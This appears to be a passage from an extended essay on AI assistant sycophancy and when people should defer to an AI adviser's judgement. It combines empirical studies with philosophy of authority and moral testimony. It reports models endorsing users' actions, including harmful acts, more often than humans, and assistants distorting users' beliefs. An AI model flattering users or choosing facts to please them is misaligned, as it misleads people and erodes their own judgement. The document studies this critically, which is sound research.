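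The researchers report that the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human advisers endorsed it 39% of the time. The models also endorsed the user's action in 47% of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to one's own work. The researchers then took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where other users had ruled against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

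These rates are less precise than they look. The formula ignores replies that neither clearly endorse nor clearly reject an action, which left a median of only 885 replies per model to the 3,027 advice requests. In the preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The human endorsement rate for the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers chose them, so any disagreement with the forum counts as sycophancy, even if it is honest. The tests ended in August 2025, so the models are also old.

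The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as a Reddit poster whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's actions. In the third, 800 people talked to GPT-4o for eight turns about a real quarrel of their own. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

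People who received endorsement felt more in the right than people who received criticism, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in their own. They were also less willing to apologise, try to put things right or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in their own. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

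One possible reason is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person less often and considered that person's point of view less. A reply can leave someone out even when every sentence in it is true. An assistant that warmly endorsed the nurse's move might never ask whether the parent wants the nurse to give up a career for it.

Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Some praised its objectivity. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement, so labelling replies as AI-generated would be a poor safeguard.

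The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and included no neutral reply, so some of the difference must come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took their attempts at neutral replies as approval. How much harm the endorsement did in the live conversations is also uncertain, because no forum had judged who was at fault and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The evidence for the "dependence" in the paper's title is what people said they would do after one conversation.

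### Three weeks of affirmation

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, balanced or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant, and followed them for three weeks. People with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The balanced version gave several points of view without taking sides, and a model then checked its replies and removed any praise.

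People in the affirming group were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people in the balanced group, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, but how those people compared with the assistant seems to have changed. The balanced group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant. In the affirming group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. The affirming group also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the assistant as to close friends and family.

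The drop in satisfaction was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The affirming and balanced groups showed no reliable difference on three of the trial's four main outcomes: how well understood people felt by other humans, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they rated themselves. The affirming group felt better just after each conversation, but the three assistants did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being.

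The trial only partly supports the example of the nurse who goes from 60% to 90%. People in the affirming group were more certain of their views than people in the challenging group, but no more certain than people in the balanced group. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one affirming conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a balanced conversation did. The large effects that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come largely from the criticism in their comparison group.

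Affirmation may lead people to stop deliberating even when it doesn't make them more certain. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or a balanced assistant. Those with the affirming assistant felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations), and expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. The nurse could remain 60% certain and still not call the friend who would have asked about night shifts.

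### Is this worse than what people do?

Maier and colleagues object that the human advice in Cheng and colleagues' comparison came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where arguing is the norm. A friend giving advice in person would presumably be kinder. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used paid online raters' judgements of the quarrels instead. In the donation experiment, live human advisers affirmed people far less often than the model did, but still in nearly half of conversations. So the objection casts doubt on the size of the gap between assistants and ordinary advisers, but not on its existence. It hardly affects the experiments with users, which compared one reply with another.

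People side with those they advise, even when this makes their advice worse. In the first two of four experiments in *Do we advise as one likes?* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), participants advised someone on whether a property was worth more or less than a stated price. They advised once on their own, and again after seeing what they believed was the other person's opinion. Their advice moved towards that opinion even when the opinion was wrong, and even when their pay depended on accuracy. They kept to the changed advice more when they expected to advise the same person again than when they expected someone new, which suggests they were partly trying to please. In a later experiment, advisers who were shown whether each piece of advice had been welcome changed their advice to get more of it accepted, much as training on ratings makes AI assistants more agreeable.

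People are therefore sycophantic too, and an assistant that agreed with users only as often as a friend does would be no worse than the friend in this respect. But Luo and colleagues' advisers moved more readily towards correct opinions than towards wrong ones, so their agreement was still some evidence that an opinion was correct. Users can't learn whether a plan is good from an assistant that endorses every plan.

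A more sympathetic defence of affirmation is that people sometimes need it. A nurse who has spent two years on a sound plan and lacks only the nerve to act on it may benefit more from encouragement than from a fresh list of risks. That is a good reason for an assistant to agree when the plan is good, and doing so isn't sycophancy. An assistant can also comfort people without endorsing what they intend to do. Telling the nurse "This is a hard choice, and you've plainly thought about what your parent needs" is kind and leaves the question open. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that comfort and endorsement can be separated, because changing a reply's verdict affected how strongly people felt they were in the right, but making its style warm and informal did not.

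Whether people want this kind of support from an AI assistant is less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal situation, either with someone close to them or with an AI. Emotional support and validation mattered much more to those asked about someone close to them. Yet when another 500 people tried all three versions of the assistant, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

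### Why routine contradiction is a poor remedy

An assistant could counter excessive agreement by routinely arguing with users. The challenging assistant in the three-week trial was instructed to point out contradictions and flaws in people's reasoning. People who talked to it were less certain of their views than people in the affirming group, which is an improvement only for those who had been too certain. They also felt less understood, found the conversations less helpful and were less inclined to act on the advice.

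An assistant can also lose credibility by contradicting users. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants held their views less firmly after talking to a disagreeable chatbot than after talking to an agreeable one, but they saw the disagreeable chatbot as highly biased and the agreeable one as unbiased. A nurse who thinks the assistant objects to everything will learn to ignore it, even when it has found a serious problem.

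An assistant that opposes every plan is as uninformative as one that supports every plan, because its answer depends on what the user said and not on whether the plan is good. If two nurses in the same position asked it whether to quit, it would urge the one leaning towards leaving to stay and the one leaning towards staying to leave. A nurse would be right to ignore such advice. The critical version of GPT-4o in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations had instructions to find fault with everyone, so it presumably persuaded some people who had done nothing wrong that they should apologise.

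In the number puzzle, about twice as many people found the rule when they saw random sequences as when they saw sequences chosen to contradict their guesses. Learning that one guess is wrong still leaves many others possible, whereas random sequences give people evidence for working out the right one.

Rathje and colleagues also found that the agreeable chatbots affected people's certainty by presenting facts on only one side, while people enjoyed the chatbots because of the validation. If that carries over to personal decisions, an assistant could be warm towards the nurse as long as it didn't choose its facts to please. It would mention the night shifts to any nurse who asked about the move, whichever way they were leaning. If it then said "I would go too", the nurse would have some reason to be more certain.

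## When it is reasonable to defer to an adviser

An honest "I would go too" can make the nurse more confident about moving. Letting that answer decide whether to move goes further, and philosophers debated when to defer in this way long before anyone could ask a machine for advice.

### Advice, facts and deference

Suppose the assistant recommends going and the nurse goes. The nurse may have weighed the recommendation along with a colleague's warning and the price of flats. The nurse may have trusted the assistant only for facts, such as how many posts are open, and then made the decision alone. Or the nurse may have gone because the assistant recommended it, deferring to the assistant on the decision itself.

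Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference by why a person continues to hold a belief. If the nurse gets the idea of moving from the assistant but comes to see why it is a good idea, she or he is no longer deferring. One way to tell is to imagine the assistant withdrawing its advice. A nurse who understands the reasons would want to know what had changed, while a nurse who is deferring would have no remaining basis for the belief.

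Howell also distinguishes three kinds of moral deference by what the adviser supplies. In empirical deference, the adviser supplies facts that bear on the question, such as how quickly the parent's health will fail. In derivative deference, the adviser works out what the person's own values imply. Howell's example is a priest who tells someone torn between honesty and honouring their parents which should take priority. In foundational deference, the person takes on a value they did not hold before. Howell finds the first kind unproblematic, the second somewhat troubling and the third the most troubling.

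People can also act on an adviser's recommendation without coming to believe it is right. Howell might wear whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming a view on whether it looks best. The nurse could ask for a career break on the assistant's suggestion while still undecided about the move.

### Raz and Zagzebski on authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006) asks what could justify submitting to someone else's will. He answers that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people who follow it. Under his normal justification thesis, a person should accept another's directives if trying to follow them would lead the person to act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them than trying to follow those reasons directly. His independence condition adds that acting in line with those reasons must matter more, on the question at hand,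 than deciding for oneself.

According to the pre-emption thesis, once both conditions hold, the directive replaces the person's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well, and doesn't care about toys, will do better by following the board than by judging each toy individually. The board has ideally already considered the members' reasons, so a member who weighed them again would count them twice. The rule defeats even weighty reasons, in Raz's phrase "winning not by weight but by kind", but only within its scope.

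An assistant can't impose duties as a board can, and the nurse breaks no rule by ignoring it. But the nurse still has to decide whether to let its judgement replace their own, and Raz's tests suit that question too. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applies them to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On Zagzebski's account, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for or against believing it. The person is justified if they conscientiously judge that a belief formed this way is more likely to survive their later reflection than one they reach on their own. Zagzebski therefore argues that believing on authority is compatible with intellectual autonomy and even follows from it, because people who consistently trust their own faculties will sometimes use them to conclude that they should trust somebody else.

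### What replacing one's own judgement gains and loses

Suppose the nurse wants to know whether they will find a post within six months. On yes-or-no questions like this, the assistant is right 80% of the time and the nurse 65%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree 41% of the time, and the assistant will be right in 68% of those cases. A nurse who always follows the assistant will be right 80% of the time, while one who sides with their own view in a random half of the disagreements will be right only 72.5% of the time. This favours pre-emption as a rule for choosing an answer.

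It works less well as a rule for deciding how sure to be. With the same figures, when the nurse and the assistant agree, their shared answer is right 88% of the time. A nurse who discarded their own reasons, as Zagzebski's thesis requires, would be 80% sure whether the two agreed or not. They would save too little for a long search in one case and perhaps too much in the other. Jäger (2016) argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* that the thesis gives especially problematic results when the person and the authority already share a belief.

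For numerical estimates, the formula for the best weight of advice shows exactly when full replacement is right. Setting w* to 1 gives:

ρ = σₐ / σᵤ

For a nurse to lose nothing useful by replacing their own estimate with an adviser's, the correlation between the two people's errors must equal the adviser's typical error divided by the nurse's. If the errors are independent, the nurse's estimate still contains information that the adviser's lacks, and replacing it discards that information. Even then, people who know that they weigh advice badly can sensibly defer to a much better adviser.

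### The argument for following a capable assistant

Someone who thinks the nurse should simply do as the assistant recommends could argue as follows:

1. The assistant tracks the reasons that apply to me better than I do.
2. If someone tracks the reasons that apply to me better than I do, their judgement should replace mine.
3. So I should follow the assistant's judgement.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise combines several claims, some much more plausible than others. The assistant probably knows more about rents and hiring times than the nurse does. But it knows only what the nurse has typed about the parent, and the nurse may have thought it too ordinary to mention that a neighbour calls every morning. The assistant can ask questions, but it has to guess which ones are worth asking.

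The nurse isn't a perfect judge of their own situation either. After a bad phone call at the end of a night shift, guilt may make the nurse forget every reason to stay. An assistant with a list of what the nurse had said mattered to them over the past month might give a fuller account of those reasons that evening than the nurse could. This is a stronger reason to wait until morning than to obey the assistant.

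The nurse also needs a way to know whether the first premise is true. Raz holds that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. A track record would be the obvious evidence, but it is hard to see how there could be one for decisions like this. Developers rarely learn how such moves turn out, and even if they did, they would not know how the same nurse would have fared in the other city.

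The nurse could test the assistant on smaller questions, but would need a lot of them. An adviser who is right 65% of the time, no better than the nurse, still has about a 26% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. A good score on questions about rent would also be weak evidence that the assistant can judge a move.

Howell describes a deeper difficulty about moral advisers. A person can check an adviser's record on moral questions only if they can recognise the right answers, and someone who can do that seems not to need to defer. Howell doesn't think this is decisive. A person might check an adviser on matters they understand and then trust it on harder ones, or might rely on other people's word that it is reliable, as most of us do with scientists. People also take directions from strangers without checking their record.

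These replies support Howell's argument more than they help the nurse. Scientists work among other experts who can catch their mistakes, but the nurse has no similar group to consult about advice on ageing parents. Drivers usually notice a wrong turning within minutes and lose little by it, but the nurse might not recognise a mistaken resignation so quickly, and it could do more harm.

Without a track record, the nurse has to judge the assistant from the conversation. Confidence and fluency are poor guides, and the assistant's agreement with the nurse may be a worse one. A better check is to describe the same facts in a new conversation while claiming to lean towards staying. If the advice changes, the assistant was responding to the nurse's leaning rather than the reasons, and the first premise is false. If the advice stays the same, the assistant has passed only a minimal test, because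 a bad adviser can also be consistent.

Placani argues that even when Raz's thesis seems to be satisfied, it may justify a person only in acting as if an authority were legitimate, not in believing that it is. That might be enough for a small step, such as the nurse asking the hospital about a career break on the assistant's advice. Asking takes little effort and commits the nurse to nothing, but the same justification is a poor basis for resigning.

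The second premise leaves out the independence condition. Placani notes that the condition is easy to meet when a club member has no interest in inflatable toys, but may fail if deciding the matter is an important exercise of the member's autonomy. It is much more likely to fail when the decision is whether to live near a parent. If the nurse moves, part of what the nurse gives the parent is having chosen to come, and nobody else can make that choice for the nurse, however accurate their judgement.

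A defender of the argument might reply that the nurse can exercise autonomy by choosing to defer. Zagzebski's account supports something like this for beliefs. But a reason based on authority is content-independent, so the nurse would have had the same reason to stay if the assistant had said "stay". That is harmless when the nurse is choosing which hospital to ring first. But if the nurse is deciding whether to be with a dying parent and would have accepted either answer, the nurse's reason for going does not include the parent.

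Deferring is sometimes better than deciding for oneself. A nurse about to sign away a pension because of a misunderstanding would be foolish to reject a correction just to make the decision alone. In less clear cases, the comparison may have no clear answer. Placani points out that people may be unable to weigh a better chance of acting on the right reasons against the value of deciding for themselves, or even to tell whether following the authority improves their decisions. The nurse, for example, has no way to weigh a 15-point gain in accuracy against the value of having made the choice.

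### Moral questions

The nurse's question is partly moral, because it concerns what a grown child owes a parent. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. Hardly anyone objects to relying on a phone to find a restaurant, but getting moral beliefs this way seems wrong to Howell and many others. The unease remains even if moral questions have objective answers and some advisers know them.

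Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, attributes the problem to a loss of understanding. A person who understands why an action is right can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words and reach the conclusion from the reasons, both here and in similar cases. Someone who has only heard "you ought to go" may know that this is true and still lack these abilities. If a cousin later moves in with the parent, a nurse who deferred will have to ask again, while one who understood the original duty can work out how much of it remains.

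Hills also argues that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change just because someone said it was right may mean well, but isn't acting for those reasons. Asking for advice is compatible with this view. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), Hills distinguishes listening to someone's arguments and then reaching one's own conclusion from trusting their verdict alone.

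McGrath (2023) adds that people expect each other to be able to give reasons for their moral views. An expert's verdict can show that something is right without showing why. If the parent asked why the nurse had given up a career, "the assistant said I should" would not answer the question. McGrath thinks deference has this drawback even when it provides moral knowledge, because the person still cannot do the right thing for the right reasons.

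In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable, and even required, when it would reduce that risk. The argument is strongest when someone else would suffer from the mistake. If the nurse were more likely to fail the parent by using their own judgement than by deferring, the parent would bear the added risk.

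Enoch still accepts that there is something "fishy" about deference, and traces it to moral emotions. These normally respond to what makes an action good or bad, such as the parent's fear of another fall. Someone who defers may care about doing whatever is right without feeling anything about what makes it right. Sreenivasen (2023) observes that other defenders of moral deference also commonly try to explain what is objectionable about it.

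Others explain the unease away. Hills reports Sliwa's argument that many of the standard examples involve people who don't know basic moral truths, such as that killing innocent people is wrong. Their ignorance is disturbing, but asking someone is a sensible way to remedy it. In the talk *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) describes Williamson as regarding the unease as a parochial preference for autonomy. McGrath rejects both explanations and argues that the inability to act for the right reasons also explains what is wrong in a range of cases involving artificial moral advisers.

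The two sides agree more about what people should do than about how to explain it. Hills accepts that some people should do what they are told, just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't copy a temperate person who can. Hills also discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it. Jones thinks Peter should accept the judgement of women who recognise it better, even when he can't see their reasons. A nurse who knows they always give in to family pressure might have similar grounds for trusting someone else about how much a parent can fairly ask.

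Enoch's argument applies to the nurse only if the assistant is the better moral judge. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to an equal. Howell's app counts against this proposal, because the unease persists even when the adviser is an expert. But the proposal fits ordinary life, where few people have shown that they are better judges than their neighbours. An assistant's knowledge of employment law doesn't show that it is a better judge of filial duty, and ChatGPT's answers in the trolley experiment give little reason to think it is a better moral judge, since it answered the same question both ways.

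The value part of the nurse's decision also includes questions that aren't moral, such as how much the nurse enjoys hospital life. Hills observes that if moral truths depended on each person's own attitudes, there would be little point in trusting anyone else's moral judgement, because their attitudes might differ from one's own. Hills rejects this view because it makes morality relative to the individual, but the reasoning suits personal preferences much better than it suits morality. The assistant might notice that the nurse has mentioned colleagues nine times and seniority once, and the nurse may recognise that this reflects what they care about. If they don't, they have no reason to start caring more about colleagues because of the count.

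### Choices that change the person choosing

So far, the nurse's values have stayed the same throughout the decision. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Paul's examples include having a child and, in a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires may all tell you they love it, but they are judging by vampires' tastes, and you would too if you joined them.

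Moving to another city is a milder change, but caring for a dying parent may not be. Suppose, as before, that moving would cost the nurse £4,000 a year and that its only benefit is time with the parent. The table gives invented values for that time.

| When the nurse judges | Yearly value of the time together | Moving compared with staying |
|---|---|---|
| Now | £3,000 | £1,000 worse |
| After two years near the parent | £6,000 | £2,000 better |
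| After two more years at the old hospital | £2,000 | £2,000 worse |

The nurse will be glad of their choice whether they move or stay. Even an assistant that predicted this perfectly could not help them decide by telling them so. Whether the nurse would be glad in two years served earlier as a test of whether moving was right, but it gives no guidance here.

Raz's normal justification thesis has the same problem. Under it, whether the nurse should defer to an adviser depends on whether doing so would help the nurse act on reasons that apply to the nurse anyway. But those reasons depend partly on whether the nurse moves. The assistant could recommend staying, which would serve the nurse's present values, or moving, which would serve the values the nurse would acquire as a result. Greater accuracy wouldn't settle which values it should serve.

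Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they would become, instead of trying to predict how much they would like it. One can object that most changes are less complete than becoming a vampire, and that other people's experience is a better guide than Paul allows. The nurse has presumably watched many families care for dying relatives. The nurse could also learn from the reports of people who moved home how often they came to resent it, and could reasonably rely on an assistant to summarise those reports. The nurse would still have to decide whether to become someone with different priorities.

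### When deference is reasonable

Suppose a nurse asks an AI assistant whether a six-month career break would affect their pension, and the assistant finds the relevant clause in the scheme's current rules and explains how it applies. The nurse can reasonably plan around the answer without working through the rules, which they may struggle to interpret. The answer doesn't depend on what the nurse values, and the scheme's staff can confirm it. The nurse also loses nothing important by not learning why the clause says what it does.

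The case for deferring weakens if any one of those features is missing. If the assistant hasn't seen the current rules, its answer justifies only a phone call to the pension scheme. If a mistake would permanently halve the pension, even a probably correct answer needs confirming first. If the question becomes whether time with the parent is worth a smaller pension, the assistant can calculate the amounts, but it would need the nurse's values to reach an answer, and the nurse has reason to want to supply those personally.

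Lack of time can justify deferring on weaker evidence. Howell accepts that people should defer when the situation is urgent and doing nothing would be disastrous, and that this can include moral questions. A nurse with an hour to answer a job offer might reasonably follow the assistant's advice to ask for an extension. But the urgency has to be real, and the advice should preferably leave the larger choice open.

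To defer thoughtfully, the nurse needs reasons for trusting this adviser on this question and some idea of what would end that trust. The nurse doesn't need to check the adviser's reasoning, which would defeat the purpose of deferring. Two nurses might both accept a forecast of eight months for the job search and save the same amount. If the hospitals in the new city then announced a hiring freeze, a nurse who had accepted the forecast because it drew on last month's listings would know to ask again, while one who didn't know what it was based on would still be planning for eight months.

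## How often users hand their judgement over

Most evidence on how often users defer to an assistant covers what they ask for, because transcripts rarely record what they did with the answer.

### Requests for a verdict

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorted users' messages by what the users wanted from the assistant. In an oracle-style request, the user asks for a finished interpretation, verdict, decision or piece of wording on a personal matter. Each of these four kinds has a counterpart in which the user asks only for help producing their own. The table applies the scheme to the nurse.

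| Task | Oracle-style request | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is my parent angry that I live so far away?" | Contextualiser: "What are some things my parent might mean by 'don't worry about me'?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Am I selfish for wanting to stay?" | Deliberator: "How do people disagree about what a grown child owes a parent?" |
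| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I go?" | Strategist: "What could I try before resigning?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write a message telling my parent I'm not coming." | Editor: "Here's my message to my parent. Make it warmer." |

The scheme classifies requests by their wording and tends to undercount how often users hand their judgement over. Asking for "a good place to start" counts as a strategist request because it doesn't require a single answer, and users who only describe their troubles count as making no request.

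Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, sorted the messages. On a test sample of 219 messages, it chose the same label as each of two human experts a little over 70% of the time, from nine options. It did worst on interpreter requests. Of the 30 messages it gave that label, one expert agreed on 9 and the other on 14. The experts put many of the rest under another oracle role, so this error affects the totals less than claims about interpretation specifically.

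Cheng and colleagues applied the scheme to two public collections of conversations, WildChat (ChatGPT users from April 2023 to May 2024) and ThoughtTrace (1,058 people in 2026). When people wanted to understand someone or judge whether something was right, over 90% of their requests in both collections were oracle-style, compared with about 45% when they were choosing what to do.

The 90% figure may reflect how people normally talk as much as how much they rely on AI. People ordinarily ask their friends "Was I wrong to say that?", and few would ask for a range of perspectives instead. Some people who ask this question want a verdict, while others want to start a conversation.

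### Is it becoming more common?

In WildChat, the share of oracle-style requests did not change significantly over time. Among personal questions, requests for interpretation and evaluation became more common, and requests for strategies became less common. As a share of all messages, only the rise in interpretation remained significant, and interpretation is also the label the classifier got wrong most often.

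The clearest increase appeared in the chat histories of 52 Americans, who let the researchers' software label 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The odds that one of a person's personal questions was oracle-style rose by a factor of 1.40 a year. If half of someone's personal questions were oracle-style at the start, the share would be 58% after one year and 73% after three.

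As a share of all the donors' messages, however, oracle-style requests stayed about level, partly because requests for ghost-written personal messages fell sharply. With the writing roles excluded, oracle-style requests rose as a share of all messages too. The donors' messages roughly doubled in number each year, and their oracle-style requests grew slightly faster, by a factor of 2.27. A typical donor was therefore asking for far more verdicts by 2026, mainly because they were using AI much more overall.

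These 52 donors are not typical of the public. All of them already used ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters, and 87 of the 139 people who qualified for the study did not complete it. The assistants also changed a great deal over the period, so the donors may have been responding to better or more decisive answers.

### What users think they ask for

Before seeing any results, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. They especially tended to underestimate their oracle-style use. Donors had ranked an oracle role near the bottom or left it out in 49% of the cases where it was among their three most frequent, compared with 19% for the other roles. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions third, though it was the most common use in their histories. They ranked asking for different perspectives on a moral question second,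 though it was the second least common.

Part of the gap may exist because donors' definitions of the roles differed from the classifier's. Yet after seeing their results, 92% agreed the report described their use accurately, and two thirds expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Another said they let AI decide when they are stressed and go back to working things out themselves when life returns to normal.

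When asked to name one change they would make, 19 of the 52 donors said they would use AI less as an oracle. The software may have encouraged that answer by describing the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", since few people like to see themselves in the first description. Even so, 25 donors said they used AI about the right amount, against 23 who said too much. Only 6 leaned towards an assistant that tells them what to do, while 22 leaned towards one that helps them reach their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. The study did not track whether anyone's habits changed.

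### Do people ask an AI for more than they would ask a person?

Cheng and colleagues also had 520 people discuss a real relationship or work decision they were unsure about. Half were told that their chat partner was an AI, and half that it was another participant. Among those told it was an AI, 20.0% of messages were oracle-style, compared with 11.1% among those told it was another participant. Most of the difference came from requests for a decision.

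The partners differed in writing style as well as label. All of them were language models, but the researchers had told the supposedly human ones to write like an ordinary participant. People may have asked those partners for fewer verdicts because of how they wrote. The gap had already appeared in people's second message, after a single reply (16.9% against 7.9%), which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A cleaner test would put both labels on identical replies, as in the trolley experiment, where the label made no difference.

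Requests for a verdict were also common among people who thought they were talking to another participant. Of these, 51% asked for at least one, compared with 65% of those who thought they were talking to an AI.

The assistant's behaviour also seems to matter. Cheng and colleagues ran their classifier on the messages from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. Oracle-style requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. People were assigned to an assistant at random, so the difference probably comes from the assistants, though it amounts to only about one message in a hundred. Flattery can't be the whole cause, because the challenging assistant drew about as many requests as the affirming one. Perhaps people are more likely to ask an assistant which side it is on when it tends to take sides. The gap did not widen over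 the three weeks, so there was no sign of a growing habit.

### Asking and adopting

These figures don't measure what people did with the answers. The nurse might ask "Should I go?", be told yes, feel disappointed and realise they want to stay. People sometimes toss a coin to find out what they want in the same way. To measure how readily people adopt an assistant's answer, researchers have to know what those people would have said without it.

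Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people hand their judgement to an AI, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", as opposed to offloading, in which a person uses the AI as an aid but keeps reasoning.

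Researchers ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. In the main one, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People who had access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

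People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers overall, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65. Getting more wrong answers from the chatbot did not reliably lower their confidence.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. A better measure is the 14-point drop in accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. People consulted it on about 53% of those puzzles, so each consultation lowered accuracy by around 27 points on average, which is still a large effect. But the chatbot's correct answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. People with access to it solved roughly 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without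 it, even though it was wrong about half the time. Their confidence rose by more than their accuracy did.

Someone who follows a wrong answer may still have thought about it. They might have read the explanation, checked it carelessly and been convinced. Shaw and Nave count both this and copying the answer without thought as surrender, because their data cannot separate the two. They also accept that surrender is not inherently irrational. Their participants, like those in the film quiz, did not know that the researchers had arranged for the AI to be wrong.

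In another experiment, people judged a chatbot's answers more carefully when they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who had neither the payment nor the feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback.

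### When an assistant's role grows too large

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant had gone beyond helping people decide. The study defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values.

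Anthropic, which ran the study with outside researchers, illustrates the three kinds of distortion with a person deciding whether to quit a job. In reality distortion, Claude would give them false ideas about how well they suit other roles. In value judgement distortion, they would start to put job titles or pay ahead of the creative fulfilment they care about. In action distortion, Claude would write a cover letter that stressed qualifications they doubted rather than their real motives, and they would send it unchanged.

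The researchers also looked for four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. These were treating the assistant as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table gives the share of all conversations rated severe.

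| What the model rated | What counts as severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically hands over moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the assistant as a supreme authority | 1 in 3,900 |
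| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on the assistant | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the assistant | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or immediate danger | 1 in 300 |

Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for any given kind of distortion. But about 40% of the conversations were about software development, where the risk was close to zero. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness.

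The jump from under 0.1% to 8% is partly due to the change of subject and partly to including moderate cases, which can be fairly mild by everyday standards. Moderate action distortion potential, for example, covers a user who keeps asking "what should I do" and hands over a few significant decisions. If the nurse asked one evening whether to go, when to resign and what to tell the parent, the conversation might qualify even if every answer was excellent. The line between mild and moderate is also uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that allows a good deal of disagreement about which cases are moderate.

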